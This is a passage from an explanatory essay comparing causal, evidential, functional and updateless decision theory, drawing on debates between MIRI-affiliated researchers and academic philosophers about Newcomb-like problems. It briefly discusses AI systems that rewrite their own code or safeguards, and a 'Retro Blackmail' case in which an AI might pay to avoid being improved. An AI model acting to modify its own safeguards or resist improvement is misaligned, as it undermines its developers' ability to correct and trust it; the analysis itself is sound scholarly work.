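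EDT is unstable too. Yudkowsky shows this with a case he calls Newcomb's Soda. A participant in a trial drinks one of two sodas, chosen at random. One gives her an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and the other for vanilla. Everyone who drinks the chocolate soda will receive $1 million, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream will receive $1,000. In earlier trials, 90% of the people who ate chocolate had drunk the chocolate soda, and 90% of those who ate vanilla had drunk the vanilla soda. When she has to pick an ice cream, an EDT agent calculates:

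Chocolate: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000

Vanilla: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000

She eats chocolate. But if she could bind herself to a flavor before drinking the soda, her choice would be no evidence of which soda she was going to get. Her chance of the million would be one half either way, so she would bind herself to eat vanilla and collect the extra $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that CDT is "not a strong candidate" for the correct theory of rational choice. They expect that using the correct theory will be rational by its own standard, whereas by CDT's standard, its followers should replace it as soon as they can. They also think that if it is rational for an agent to bind itself to an act, it is rational for the agent to behave predictably as though it had. Behaving this way saves the trouble and expense of binding itself, and it works even if the agent had no warning.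 They report that some causal decision theorists, including Joyce and Simon Burgess, accept that CDT is inconsistent over time and hold that this inconsistency is rational.

A causal decision theorist can also deny that there is any inconsistency. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he knew that the Sirens would change what he wanted. A CDT agent who binds herself to one-box expects no such change, since she prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 both before and after the prediction. She binds herself because committing before the prediction causes the box to be full, and deciding afterward doesn't. Yudkowsky imagines his opponents giving this reply and answers that the agent gets the same money whether she commits in advance or takes one box on the spot, so the timing shouldn't matter to her. If an EDT agent can't justify changing her mind about the ice cream by saying that her choice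 is different news at different times, a CDT agent can't justify changing hers by saying that her choice has different effects at different times.

This is a fair demand for equal treatment, but it assumes that two decisions are the same if their outcomes are the same. A causal decision theorist thinks that what an agent brings about also counts. Yudkowsky says at this point in his paper that he hasn't yet argued for the assumption. The self-modification argument therefore shows that CDT has an odd feature, which its defenders admit, but it shows that the feature is a defect only to someone who already judges decisions by their outcomes alone.

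### Theories that need no alteration

For AI safety, the oddity matters even if it isn't a philosophical error. LessWrong's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* says that inconsistent AI systems have an incentive to modify themselves, which is risky. A builder who has checked a system's safeguards wants it to keep them. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them isn't motivated to change them over time. They try to prove that UDT's way of making decisions meets this definition.

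Their simplest proof concerns the version of UDT that picks a whole policy at once. Take any policy m that includes acts of self-modification. There is a second policy, eff(m), that produces the same outward behaviour without them. If m has a robot solder its own circuits so that it will act differently tomorrow, eff(m) has it pretend to solder and then act differently tomorrow anyway. Assume that the world is fair, in the sense that payoffs depend only on outward behaviour. Then

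E(u ∣ m) = E(u ∣ eff(m))

where u is the agent's utility, so the agent never does better by altering itself. A CDT agent can't use this shortcut, because tomorrow it will choose afresh and won't do what the pretence requires.

Demski and colleagues find this proof unsatisfying because the agent makes one enormous calculation at the start, which leaves no later decision for it to trust. Real agents have to do new thinking as they go. The original version of UDT works out one response at a time. Their first proof for this version assumes that the agent never has coordination problems with itself, which they call "bold and unjustifiable". In another proof, the agent knows that its later choices will come from the same rule but not what they will be. It still has to know how good its later choice will be, or overestimate it. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before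 you know what it is.

These are sketches, and as far as Demski and colleagues know, nobody had published such a theorem for UDT before. For more than a decade, the argument that UDT is stable was attractive but informal. Stability also doesn't show that UDT is correct, because a rule that told its agent never to do anything would be perfectly stable too. Failing the stability test may still count against CDT.

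### "I am an algorithm"

Behind these arguments is a view about what an agent is. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Garrabrant described a picture of the world in which "I am an algorithm" rather than "I am a physical object". He said that this picture is obvious to people on LessWrong, because it runs through the forum's whole philosophy, but that most decision theorists haven't really considered it. He arranged decision theories in a cube whose three axes are algorithm or physical object, CDT or EDT, and updateless or not. He thinks FDT is mostly about the first axis, and he sees the 2017 paper on FDT mainly as an attempt to argue for the algorithm view.

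An algorithm can run in several places at once, as addition does in two calculators. If I am an algorithm, then my deliberation is the algorithm running, and my conclusion is what it returns wherever it runs, which can include my twin in the next room and a predictor's model of me. A physical object is in only one place, so if I am one, my twin is somebody else and the model is a fact about the predictor.

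In the twin prisoner's dilemma, Yudkowsky and Soares's FDT agent notices that her twin is following the same reasoning she is doing now, and asks how that reasoning should conclude. She cooperates, even if she doesn't care about her twin. She ignores what she would get by defecting alone, because the same reasoning can't lead her to defect and her twin to cooperate.

Philosophers distinguish types from tokens. The word "the" printed twice on a page is one type and two tokens. Yudkowsky and Soares use this distinction to say that a CDT agent imagines changing one token of her decision, while an FDT agent imagines changing the type.

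Demski amended Garrabrant's description. He said that an agent controls what its algorithm returns but can't change the whole algorithm, so it makes little sense for it to compare different algorithms. He proposed splitting the first axis into three positions. An agent might identify with a single instance of itself and choose that instance's act, identify with all its instances and choose one act for them all, or identify with its policy and choose the whole policy.

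FDT is easy to apply to exact copies and harder to apply to people. Beckstead asked how much someone must resemble me before I should count her choice as mine. For example, how many extra votes does my candidate get if I decide to vote for him? Demski said he would look at how strongly the other voters' decisions correlate with his, after setting aside some of what he knows about them, a step he called "ad hoc". In practice, he thought the answer would usually be close to one vote, because very few voters would change their minds over an argument like this. That may be right about elections, but it doesn't give Beckstead a general rule, and no one can apply FDT to ordinary people until someone supplies one.

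Yudkowsky and Soares are more cautious than Garrabrant about metaphysics. They take no position on what a computation is, and they need only the claim that an agent should choose as if it were choosing for every instance of its computation. Someone could accept this without believing that they are literally an algorithm. But if they were one, that would explain why the advice is good, and without that claim the advice needs some other defence.

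### One question for brains and machines

In November 2019, Bensinger argued that asking what makes a decision good in an AI and asking what makes it good in a brain are two ways of posing the same question. He was rejecting the idea that MIRI has a theory of how machines should choose and philosophers have a theory of how people should. He made the argument in the discussion of Shlegeris's *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum.

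Bensinger compared decisions to arithmetic. People and calculators use different methods, but the same rules of arithmetic apply to both, and someone who does half a calculation in her head and half on a machine is doing arithmetic throughout. Likewise, whether a way of deciding works correctly doesn't depend on whether it runs in a brain or on a computer. He also saw no deep difference between a person who builds an AI to solve a problem, an AI that builds a second AI, and an agent that refines its own reasoning over time. Each hands a decision to a later reasoner. These cases differ in many practical ways, but so do two designs of AI, and nobody thinks that each design needs its own decision theory.

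He added that the theories give conflicting recommendations to humans too. If someone invented a way to copy human minds tomorrow, a supporter of CDT could face a real prisoner's dilemma with a copy of herself. She should defect according to CDT and cooperate according to UDT. He thought cases with copies and predictors are useful now because they expose confusions about "control" and "choice" that everyday cases hide, much as science-fiction cases have helped philosophers think about personal identity.

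Bensinger also thought the strange behaviour that CDT and EDT recommend is a sign that people misunderstand something basic about decisions. Clearing this up is ordinary work for analytic philosophers, and he wished more of them would do it. Contrary to a common assumption, he said, MIRI had never worried that developers would build CDT into an AI by mistake, and he was happy for good reasoning to arise in a system without anyone explicitly programming it.

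Bensinger is right that it doesn't matter what an agent is made of. CDT doesn't mention neurons, and Parfit's hitchhiker would face the same problem if he were a robot. But for that same reason, the point doesn't count against the standard view. Parfit distinguishes the rationality of having a disposition from the rationality of acting on it, and he does so within a single human life, with no machine or engineer involved. To answer Parfit, Bensinger needs a reason to judge acts by the rules that produce them, and he turned to a minority tradition in academic philosophy to find one.

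### The decision theorist as engineer and tester

Preston Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) named the tradition and tried to supply its missing foundations. A success-first theory aims to bring rationality closer to success than CDT and EDT do. The chapter appeared in a collection of academic essays. According to *Newcomb's Problem* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, most of the other contributors hold the orthodox view that rationality applies primarily to choices.

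Greene thinks a decision theorist should work like an engineer when she invents theories and like a scientist when she tests them. A pharmacologist finds the right drug by trying drugs and seeing which patients recover, not by deriving it from axioms. Greene finds the same attitude in Thomas Schelling, who asked pairs of people to name heads or tails, with a prize for both if their answers matched. In standard game theory the two answers are equivalent, so each player picks at random, which wins half the time. Most real people say "heads" and do much better. Schelling concluded that the best rule one can find is rational, however one justifies it.

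The decision theorist experiments in thought. She fills in the details of a case, assumes that the agent's beliefs match the true chances and that the agent has unlimited power to calculate, and works out the average result. The result depends on what she varies. If she varies the *act* in Newcomb's problem and holds the prediction fixed, everyone who takes both boxes ends up $1,000 richer than if she had taken one. If she varies the *decision theory* that the agent uses, the prediction varies with it, and agents whose theory recommends one box tend to get the million. Both results describe causal effects. Greene therefore thinks that one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about which experiment to run, and needn't disagree about expected utility.

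In the smoking lesion problem, the two experiments give the same result. Neither smoking nor having a theory that recommends it causes the lesion, so an agent who abstains only loses the pleasure of smoking. Greene can therefore recommend both one-boxing and smoking, as FDT does, without appealing to the logical outputs of functions.

Greene runs the same tests on earlier success-first theories. Gauthier doesn't say from what time an agent should evaluate her plans, and McClennen's resolute chooser gets no help if nobody warned her of the prediction. Christopher Meacham proposed in 2010 that an agent should follow the strategy she would have chosen from her initial beliefs, before she had any evidence. Greene applies this to a prediction made at noon on 1 July 2017. On a causal reading, the agent must ask how likely it is, setting aside all her evidence, that noon on that day is still to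 come. If the probability is above about 0.001, she should be a one-boxer, since a small chance of causing the box to be full outweighs the thousand dollars. If it is lower, she should take both boxes. It is hard to see what could determine this probability. Greene suggests that FDT might avoid the difficulty because it doesn't depend on causation and time, but he leaves that to be tested.

Bensinger's claim that MIRI belongs to this tradition is right about the motive but only partly right about the theory. Greene's causal experiment starts when an agent could adopt a decision theory. If the predictor made her prediction before the agent was born, nothing the agent adopts can influence it. Greene says that studying such a case tests an "agent generator", meaning whatever process produces agents of that kind, rather than the agent's own rationality. FDT still recommends one-boxing in this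 case, as long as the prediction depends on the same decision function as the agent's choice. Greene's method therefore doesn't fully support FDT, and the cases where it falls short matter to MIRI because a programmer is an agent generator.

### From the builder's reason to the agent's

CDT itself recommends that builders install a different decision theory. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that it recommends paying a blackmailer but also recommends building agents that refuse. So both sides can agree about what to build while disagreeing about what it is rational to do. The AI-safety side still needs a reason why the best rule to build into an agent also determines what it is rational for that agent to do.

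Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the gap is absurd. They say supporters of every theory would be delighted to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because she will get more of what she wants. They think it would be strange if a different theory were correct and loving parents had to hide the textbooks from her. But a causal decision theorist can explain the parents' delight by pointing out that their daughter's character will cause future predictors to fill her boxes. If the parents stood beside her after a prediction and saw that both boxes were full, they would want her to take both.

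Soares and Fallenstein concede a point that supports this reply. They agree that if a programmer can change one of the two agents in the prisoner's dilemma after the copying but before the game, she should make it defect. So a builder has reason to install cooperation if she acts before the copying, but not if she acts after it. The argument depends on giving the earlier moment authority over the later one. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, observes that standard decision theory gives special authority to the present. His opponents can ask why an agent should defer to a past moment instead.

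A builder has a further reason to want an agent that accepts one-boxing as rational. If she installs a habit of one-boxing in an agent that still judges acts by CDT, the agent will see good reason to get around the habit once the boxes are filled. But this is only a reason to want the agent to hold that belief, and as Parfit replied to Gauthier, a useful belief may be false.

Garrabrant's picture offers an answer that doesn't depend on the authority of the past. If the agent is an algorithm, the builder's reason doesn't have to transfer to the agent, because both are asking what this algorithm should return, given everywhere that it runs. The picture also explains the concession about the programmer. When she edits one machine after the copying, she replaces one instance with a different program and leaves the other as it was. The agent can't do that by deliberating, because its twin's deliberation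 will end in the same way. A causal decision theorist agrees that it will, but thinks the agent at time 3 is still in the programmer's position, since it can affect only the machine it is in.

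## The view that the two sides answer different questions

Some people in both communities think most of the dispute comes from treating two questions as one. If AI-safety researchers are asking which program to install, and philosophers are asking which act is rational, then "one-box" may be the right answer to the first question and "two-box" the right answer to the second.

### Criterion and procedure

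Ben Garfinkel, an AI-governance researcher, put this view to Bensinger in the 2019 discussion where Bensinger argued that good decisions in brains and in machines raise a single question. Garfinkel agreed with that but distinguished a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. A criterion of rightness states what makes an act rational, whether or not anyone reasons by it. A decision procedure is the method an agent actually uses to choose. People use "CDT" for both, so Garfinkel labeled them separately. R_CDT is the claim that a decision is rational only if it would cause the largest expected increase in value. P_CDT is the procedure of taking only actions that are rational according to R_CDT.

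Someone who accepts R_CDT can have excellent reasons to avoid P_CDT. Building an agent is itself an act, and by R_CDT it can be rational to build a one-boxer. Garfinkel was sympathetic to CDT but didn't want anyone to build AI systems that consistently act on it. As far as he knew, the few other people he had met who favoured CDT didn't want this either. He thought philosophers usually mean R_CDT and AI-safety researchers usually mean P_CDT.

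MacAskill draws the same distinction in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* and explains it with chess. Checkmate decides who wins, but a player who thought only about checkmate would play badly. She does better with rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early. Similarly, a utilitarian may do more good by almost never lying than by working out the consequences of each lie. MacAskill reads Yudkowsky and Soares as mostly asking which theory will produce the most utility if an agent runs it, which is a question about procedures. In that case FDT is "not playing the same game" as CDT and EDT, and he finds it odd that their paper compares the three as rivals. He doesn't think FDT would be the best procedure either, because no brain could do its calculations at every moment. The best procedure would instead be a messy set of shortcuts suited to the agent's surroundings and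 computing power.

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran offered a friendlier version in 2026, in a comment on an essay by Elias Schmied. Easwaran thinks that CDT is right about which act is rational and FDT is right about which decision algorithm is rational. He takes Newcomb's problem to show that the rational algorithm doesn't always output the rational act. He compared this to the conflict between judging each act by its consequences, as in act utilitarianism, and judging acts by the rules they follow, as in rule utilitarianism.

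FDT's defenders mostly reject this view. Bensinger told Garfinkel that researchers around MIRI care primarily about the criterion of rightness. He said this was partly why Yudkowsky and Soares called their theory "functional" and not "algorithmic", since it is about which outputs an agent should produce, whatever steps she takes to produce them. A commenter whom Schmied addressed as Eliezer, apparently Yudkowsky, told Easwaran that FDT takes the agent's algorithm as fixed and specifies what it should output, rather than evaluating algorithms as things one could swap for others.

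Garfinkel had written down a criterion that such people might accept, which he called R_UDT. According to R_UDT, an action is rational only if it would have been chosen by whichever procedure would produce the most expected value if the agent followed it consistently over her lifetime. R_UDT and R_CDT are rivals because they give opposite verdicts on the same hitchhiker at the same cash machine with the same information. Garfinkel also observed that the abstract of the 2017 paper on FDT refers to normative principles, so philosophers had good reason to read the theory as a rival to theirs.

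Demski proposed a slightly different criterion, on which the best policy is the one with the highest expected utility by the agent's prior. MacAskill objected that this would make people ignore what they learn. Suppose he expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tried both and preferred hummus. By his prior, he should still choose avocado. Demski answered that the prior ranks whole policies, and one available policy is to eat whichever sandwich you turn out to like. By the prior, this does better than always choosing avocado. Demski's criterion therefore matches the usual advice about sandwiches, but departs from it when something else, such as a predictor's behaviour, depends on what the agent would do in a situation.

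### How much is semantic?

Paul Christiano, an AI-alignment researcher, gave the best-known statement of the reconciling view in an interview with Robert Wiblin. People in both communities disagree about whether to count only causes or also correlations, the issue raised by Newcomb's problem, and Christiano took this to be a real disagreement. He thought the dispute about updatelessness, raised by counterfactual mugging, was largely semantic. Someone who builds AI systems wants to know how a machine should decide, and he expected everyone to answer that specific question with something updateless. "Hopefully," he said, nobody thinks that one should make an AI that uses CDT, since causal decision theorists can see that doing so would have bad consequences. The remaining difference is over which questions are interesting and how to use words such as "right". The two communities can use such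 words differently without much harm because they seldom need to talk to each other.

Christiano gives practical advice that doesn't depend on settling the philosophical question. When he decides whether to reveal something he heard in confidence, he considers both the effects of revealing it and what would have happened if people had expected him to reveal it, since they might never have told him. He treats this as a good first approximation in many situations. A causal decision theorist can adopt it as a habit, because people find out who keeps secrets.

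He also mentioned a possible disagreement about facts. If he were the hitchhiker at the cash machine, he would be open to the idea that he might be inside the head of someone reasoning about him. If he were, withholding the money could affect whether the driver picks up the real hitchhiker, so even a causal decision theorist who cares about the real hitchhiker would have a reason to pay. But this reason applies only if the driver's reasoning is detailed enough to contain something that thinks it is standing at a cash machine.

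### Judging acts and dispositions separately

MacAskill thinks one can keep CDT and still give the AI-safety side most of what it wants. He credits the rationalist community with paying more attention than academics do to what sort of agent to become, and proposes that CDT should judge that too. On his global causal decision theory, the right act, character, rule or anything else is the one with the highest expected utility, calculated causally. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the right act, but the right kind of person to be can be one who cooperates, for example if she will face many such dilemmas or other people can tell what she is like.

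MacAskill doesn't like to call this "rational irrationality", because no single thing is both rational and irrational. He doesn't have to claim that an agent can satisfy both verdicts. No agent can, because someone who is truly disposed to cooperate won't defect. Similarly, a doctor may say that the best diet for a patient will occasionally make him eat something he would be better off without.

A more serious limit of the proposal is that it also evaluates dispositions by their causal effects. Parfit's point against Gauthier therefore applies to it too, because once the hitchhiker is home, the best disposition for him is one that lets him keep the money. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, which Schmied posted in July 2026, makes a related objection using counterfactual mugging. If the agent never thought about such an offer before the coin fell, then by the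 time she considers her dispositions, she already knows she is not in the world where paying would have earned her $10,000. Under global CDT she should refuse, whether she evaluates her act or her character, while under UDT she should pay.

### Commitment theory

Schmied himself proposes that we stop calling the AI-safety project decision theory. He starts from the kind of blackmail that Stormy tried on Donald. Everyone agrees that a victim who foresees the blackmail and can bind himself to refuse should do so. Schmied generalises this by inviting the reader to commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to, which he calls "the great commitment". Decision theory would then be the study of which choices are rational, and commitment theory the study of how people should bind their future selves to make irrational ones.

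Under this description, a hitchhiker who has made the commitment stands at the cash machine, wishes he could keep his $1,000, admits that paying is irrational, and pays. Schmied thinks people can do this, much as someone may get up early because she resolved to the night before. He describes it as loyalty to one's past self. He claims that the great commitment gives the same recommendations as FDT without requiring anyone to accept that paying is rational or that a choice can affect the past.

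Schmied doesn't hold this view himself. He thinks LessWrong's way of thinking is closer to the truth and that the reframing ultimately fails, because nobody can explain why the recommended acts are correct without doing metaphysics. He offered the reframing as a way to start a conversation in which people could agree on smaller claims before reaching the hard ones. When a commenter asked how this had gone in practice, he said he hadn't yet had such a conversation.

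The questioner was Dai, who didn't want to give up the word "rational". He takes rationality to be a central part of the question of what one should do. He saw no reason to concede that people should make their future selves irrational until someone had ruled out a more elegant theory, on which people should always do what is rational. He also worried that the compromise would win over more people in the short run but leave them with different concepts. His objection is evidence against Christiano's diagnosis, at least as a description of what people mean, because if the dispute were only about usage, Dai, who founded updateless decision theory, should have been content to let the philosophers keep the word.

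The commenter addressed as Eliezer made the more technical objection that a CDT agent who makes a grand commitment becomes "Son of CDT" rather than an FDT agent. This objection bears on Christiano's claim that everyone agrees about what to build.

### What a causal decision theorist would build

Son of CDT is the program that a CDT agent would choose for itself, or for a successor, if it could choose any program. According to Soares and Fallenstein, CDT recommends at time t a program that will forever do what would have been best according to causal reasoning carried out at t. *Son of CDT*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, places the program between CDT and UDT. A UDT agent chooses as if she controlled everything logically correlated with her decision, whereas Son of CDT chooses as if it controlled only the correlates causally downstream of its own creation.

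An example shows the difference. An agent that has always followed CDT will play Newcomb's problem on 1 May, once against each of two perfect predictors. On 1 February, the first predictor copies the agent's code, works out everything the agent will later do, including any changes it will make to itself, and either fills box B or leaves it empty. On 1 March, the agent rewrites its own code. On 1 April, the second predictor reads the new code and then prepares a separate set of boxes.

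When the agent plans its new program, it can still influence the April prediction, so it includes an instruction to take one box in that game. It can't influence the first predictor's February prediction. Her box B is already full or empty, and taking both boxes will bring in an extra $1,000 either way, so the agent writes in an exception for her game. The first predictor foresaw this exception and had left box B empty.

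| Agent | February prediction | April prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT throughout | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Son of CDT from 1 March | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| UDT from the start | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |

The exception costs the agent the first million, but an agent following CDT wouldn't see this as a reason to leave the exception out. To do so, it would have to treat its choice in March as settling what a predictor did in February.

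The dates are only a rough guide, because what matters is whether the change influences the prediction. Soares and Fallenstein show this with a case they call Retro Blackmail. A researcher has a copy of an AI system's original source code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the system $150 million each unless the system pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that the system will pay. The system learns all this and can rewrite itself before he makes his prediction, but he will base the prediction on the original code. The system reasons that nothing it does now will affect what the researcher's model of it does. If the model pays, the researcher will release the virus, and a system that has bound itself to refuse will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that the system might pay as much as $49 million to avoid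 being improved. A UDT agent would refuse to pay and expect the researcher's model of it to refuse for the same reason, so the researcher would not release the virus.

Bensinger and Garfinkel disagreed about how far Son of CDT's cooperation extends. Bensinger imagined a woman who adopts it at 20 and later has to decide whether to vote along with a group of people who think as she does. He said that she would coordinate with them if they had come to think alike during the summer after her birthday, but not the summer before, and he found this distinction arbitrary. Garfinkel replied that she wouldn't take such correlations into account at all, since changing herself doesn't cause anyone else to vote differently. On Arbital's definition, Garfinkel is right if the others merely came to resemble her. Bensinger's example works only if her new way of deciding influenced theirs, for instance because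 she talked them into it.

So both sides can agree that nobody should build a CDT agent and still disagree about what to build in its place. A causal decision theorist who writes an agent's code on 1 March will want the February exception, but someone who accepts UDT won't. The disagreement also goes beyond updatelessness. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a version of CDT that selects whole policies, but still evaluates them causally, refuses ordinary blackmail but pays in Retro Blackmail. To refuse in Retro Blackmail, an agent must also treat its decision as determining what a model of its old code decides. Whether it should do so is part of the dispute about causes and correlations that Christiano considered real. During his exchange with Bensinger, Garfinkel became less confident that the different criteria would converge on the same design.

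How much this matters depends on who has made predictions from old information. Schmied thinks it matters very little for people, because before they committed, nobody had modelled them closely enough to tell a future follower of FDT from a future Son of CDT. That is plausible for a person in a desert, but the argument is weaker for software, since anyone who keeps a copy of a program's original code can use it to make predictions years later. Another commenter on Schmied's essay raised a larger practical difference. EDT may recommend cooperating with distant civilisations whose decisions resemble ours, even though we will never exchange signals with them. Neither CDT nor the commitments it would have us make recommend this.

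Developers don't write a decision theory into language models, so what a model does in these cases depends on its training. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems. Some questions had uncontroversial answers and tested competence, while others asked about points on which decision theorists disagree. Answers to the second kind varied considerably between models, and those of the more competent models tended to favour EDT. Models have changed a great deal since then. A model's answers are also better evidence of which criterion it endorses in conversation than of which procedure it follows when it acts.

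### Someone who already faces the choice

The great commitment is easiest to defend for someone who makes it in time. Suppose the hitchhiker first hears of it at the cash machine. CDT gives him a reason to commit himself from now on, because future drivers may be able to tell, but no reason to make the commitment cover the ride he has already had. Under Schmied's wording, people should do what it *would have been* good to commit to, which does cover that ride. But only the forward-looking part of this commitment follows from the causal argument that everyone accepts. As one of his readers pointed out, the commitment would make her updateless only about things she learned after making it.

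In a second post of July 2026, *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, Schmied accepted that this is where the real disagreement lies. His example is an AI that someone creates and immediately blackmails, before it can rewrite itself or commit to anything. Agents who refuse are better off, which gives people a reason to become such agents in advance, but this AI had no chance to do so before it was blackmailed. Schmied sees three ways to explain why it should still refuse. Perhaps other branches of reality exist, and its refusal prevents the blackmail there. Perhaps refusing makes the reality in which it was blackmailed impossible, so that something else happened instead. Or perhaps the AI is an abstract computation, which determines whether the blackmail occurs in the physical world. These are all claims about what exists, and he complains that FDT's defenders leave them unstated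 while they argue about the meaning of "rational". He finds something like them credible, and says in the series introduction, *Decision theory and metaphysics*, that he goes on to argue for them.

A commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* denied that FDT needs any of this, and said that someone can have ordinary beliefs about what exists and still hold that an act is good if it belongs to the most successful strategy. Schmied asked in what sense refusing is the most successful strategy for the newly created AI, which will be worse off if it refuses. The commenter is right that the position is coherent, since R_UDT doesn't mention other worlds. But Schmied wants a reason for that AI to accept R_UDT, and the commenter only restates the criterion.

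Dai replied that his first post on UDT had been open about its assumptions, including the possibility that all mathematical structures exist. If every possible world exists, it makes sense for an agent to keep considering the worlds that her observations seem to rule out. But this argument may not cover versions of counterfactual mugging that replace the coin with a distant digit of pi. That digit is the same in every possible world, and Dai sees no sense in saying that impossible worlds exist too.

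### If there is no fact about what is rational

These arguments about the AI and the hitchhiker assume realism about rationality, the view that there are facts about which acts are rational and that these facts don't depend on how anyone uses the word. If realism is right, R_CDT and R_UDT can't both be true. Garfinkel had an objection to each. R_CDT implies that people shouldn't follow it as a procedure, which he counted as some evidence against it. R_UDT breaks what he called the "Don't Make Things Worse Principle", which is very similar to MacAskill's Guaranteed Payoffs. He gave the second objection more weight, but said that he had only his intuition to support this. Bensinger answered that a general policy of obeying the principle makes things worse, and that a CDT agent who could give the principle up would do so. Garfinkel could accept this, because R_CDT is about acts, and the best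 policy can include bad acts. Neither of them had a way to settle the disagreement that didn't already favour his own side.

Garfinkel also considered the possibility that no criterion of rationality is correct. He thought that AI-safety researchers would then have even less reason to read academic decision theory, since the question it addresses would have no answer. But plenty of answerable questions would remain. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* points out that a physical agent will do whatever its software and the laws of physics dictate, so asking which theory is better for it means asking what would happen if something were different. One could imagine that a miracle overrides the agent's programming at the moment of choice, or that the agent had a different program all along. These correspond to Greene's two experiments, the first of which varies the act and the second the theory. Causal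 decision theorists and their opponents agree about the results of both.

Anti-realism doesn't settle what the hitchhiker at the cash machine should do, so he still has to decide whether to pay. He can do this by asking what he cares about. If he cares only about how his life goes from here, he will keep the money. But he might also care about being someone who keeps his word, or about what happens in worlds other than his own. Dai allowed for this last kind of preference in his first post on UDT, suggesting that people might care directly about mathematical structures, whether or not those structures physically exist. Schmied doubts that anyone could care about a world without believing, at some level, that it is real. But if someone can, then a hitchhiker who pays and one who doesn't may want different things without either being mistaken.

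## Does earning more show that a theory is right?

Much of the case for FDT is that agents who follow it do better. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, FDT agents get more utility than CDT agents in Newcomb's problem, more than EDT agents in the smoking lesion problem, and more than either in Parfit's hitchhiker. They measure this by the average utility we should expect an agent to get if she faces the same dilemma repeatedly.

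### Two ways to count the same money

With a different measure, the winner can change. Suppose the boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent and the predictor is right 99% of the time. A hundred people who always take one box face the problem, and so do a hundred who always take both. Typical results would be:

| | Find box B full | Find box B empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | 99 people get $1,000,000 | 1 person gets nothing | $990,000 |
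| Always take both | 1 person gets $1,001,000 | 99 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

The one-boxers average $979,000 more. But among people who find box B full, and also among those who find it empty, those who take both boxes get $1,000 more than those who take only box B.

The same pattern occurs in medical statistics, where a drug can seem to help patients overall while harming both the mild cases and the severe ones. If the drug affects how severe a case becomes, the overall figure is the right one to use because it includes that benefit. If it doesn't, the comparison within each group is the right one. In Newcomb's problem, the two sides disagree about which comparison to use because they disagree about whether an agent's choice has any bearing on which column she is in.

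In a 2019 comment on *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz accepted that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He thought a better test was how a theory performs over a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. Selfish CDT agents generally do better on that test, because someone already facing a full box or a blackmailer's letter gains by following CDT. He added that he couldn't prove his test was better.

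The reader had objected that such situations can't arise. If the predictor never errs, nobody who would take both boxes ever sees a full one, so no CDT agent ever gets the $1,001,000. Schwarz answered that he meant predictors who sometimes err. With such predictors the situations can arise, but only rarely, so they have little weight in an average.

FDT agents do take a predictor's errors into account. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who demands $1,000 by letter and threatens damage worth $1,000,000. If she has a 0.09% chance of mistaking someone who would refuse for someone who would pay, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000. An FDT agent therefore refuses, even after it has received the letter and stands to lose $1,000,000. If the error rate were 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 on average and the agent would pay. (Their paper misprints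 this rate as 0.011%.) Schwarz thinks the error rate is irrelevant once the letter has arrived.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Philosophers discussed this argument long before FDT existed. They call it the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, after a taunt that Lewis reported in 1981. He concluded that neither side could use it to refute the other. Later work has explained why and tried to break the deadlock.

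Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, defends the two-boxers with a case he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are as in Newcomb's problem, but an observer fills the opaque one if she judges that the agent has blue eyes. Blue has blue eyes, takes one box every month and usually gets $1,000,000. Green has green eyes, takes both and usually gets $1,000. Blue is richer, yet he gives up $1,000 a month, and Green could not have done better. Even EDT recommends taking both boxes here, because each man already knows the colour of his eyes. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is similar. If the predictor uses a brain scan, one-boxers tend to have whatever feature the scan detects, and people with that feature get better opportunities.

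One-boxers will reply that people can choose how many boxes to take but can't choose their eye colour. In *Richness and rationality*, Bales (2018) argues that this reply doesn't settle the matter. He suggests both sides could accept that comparing people's winnings shows whose decision was rational only if their circumstances are alike in everything except their decisions and whatever those decisions make a difference to. A causal decision theorist takes "make a difference" to mean "cause". She finds the comparison unfair because one-boxers usually face a full box and two-boxers an empty one, and their decisions didn't cause that difference. An evidential decision theorist takes it to mean "provide evidence", and so finds the comparison fair. The argument therefore works against CDT only if one has already rejected CDT's account of making a difference. FDT interprets making a difference as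 subjunctive dependence, which makes the comparison fair even when the boxes are transparent.

Schwarz (2021), in *Why ain'cha rich?*, reaches the same conclusion by asking when two people face the same choice. He imagines giving a dinner at which supporters of CDT order from a five-star menu, while supporters of EDT must choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The first group eats better, but nobody would count this in favour of CDT. He thinks someone who sees a million in box B and someone who sees nothing there also face different choices. Followers of FDT treat these as two instances of one situation. Schwarz admits he has no neutral justification for treating them as different situations, but he thinks his opponents have none for their view either.

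Followers of EDT are in an awkward position, because the argument they use against CDT also works against them. They take both boxes when the boxes are transparent, so FDT agents end up richer than they do. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, argues that EDT has a further fault, which is that its followers can foresee regretting their decisions. One of his examples concerns baseball. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees gains $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox gains $2 or loses $1. Before the agent bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether her bet will win. If she hears that it will, then by EDT's reckoning the Red Sox bring her $2 and the Yankees only $1. If she hears that it will lose, the Red Sox cost her $1 and the Yankees $2. So she backs the Red Sox whatever she hears. Her average result is

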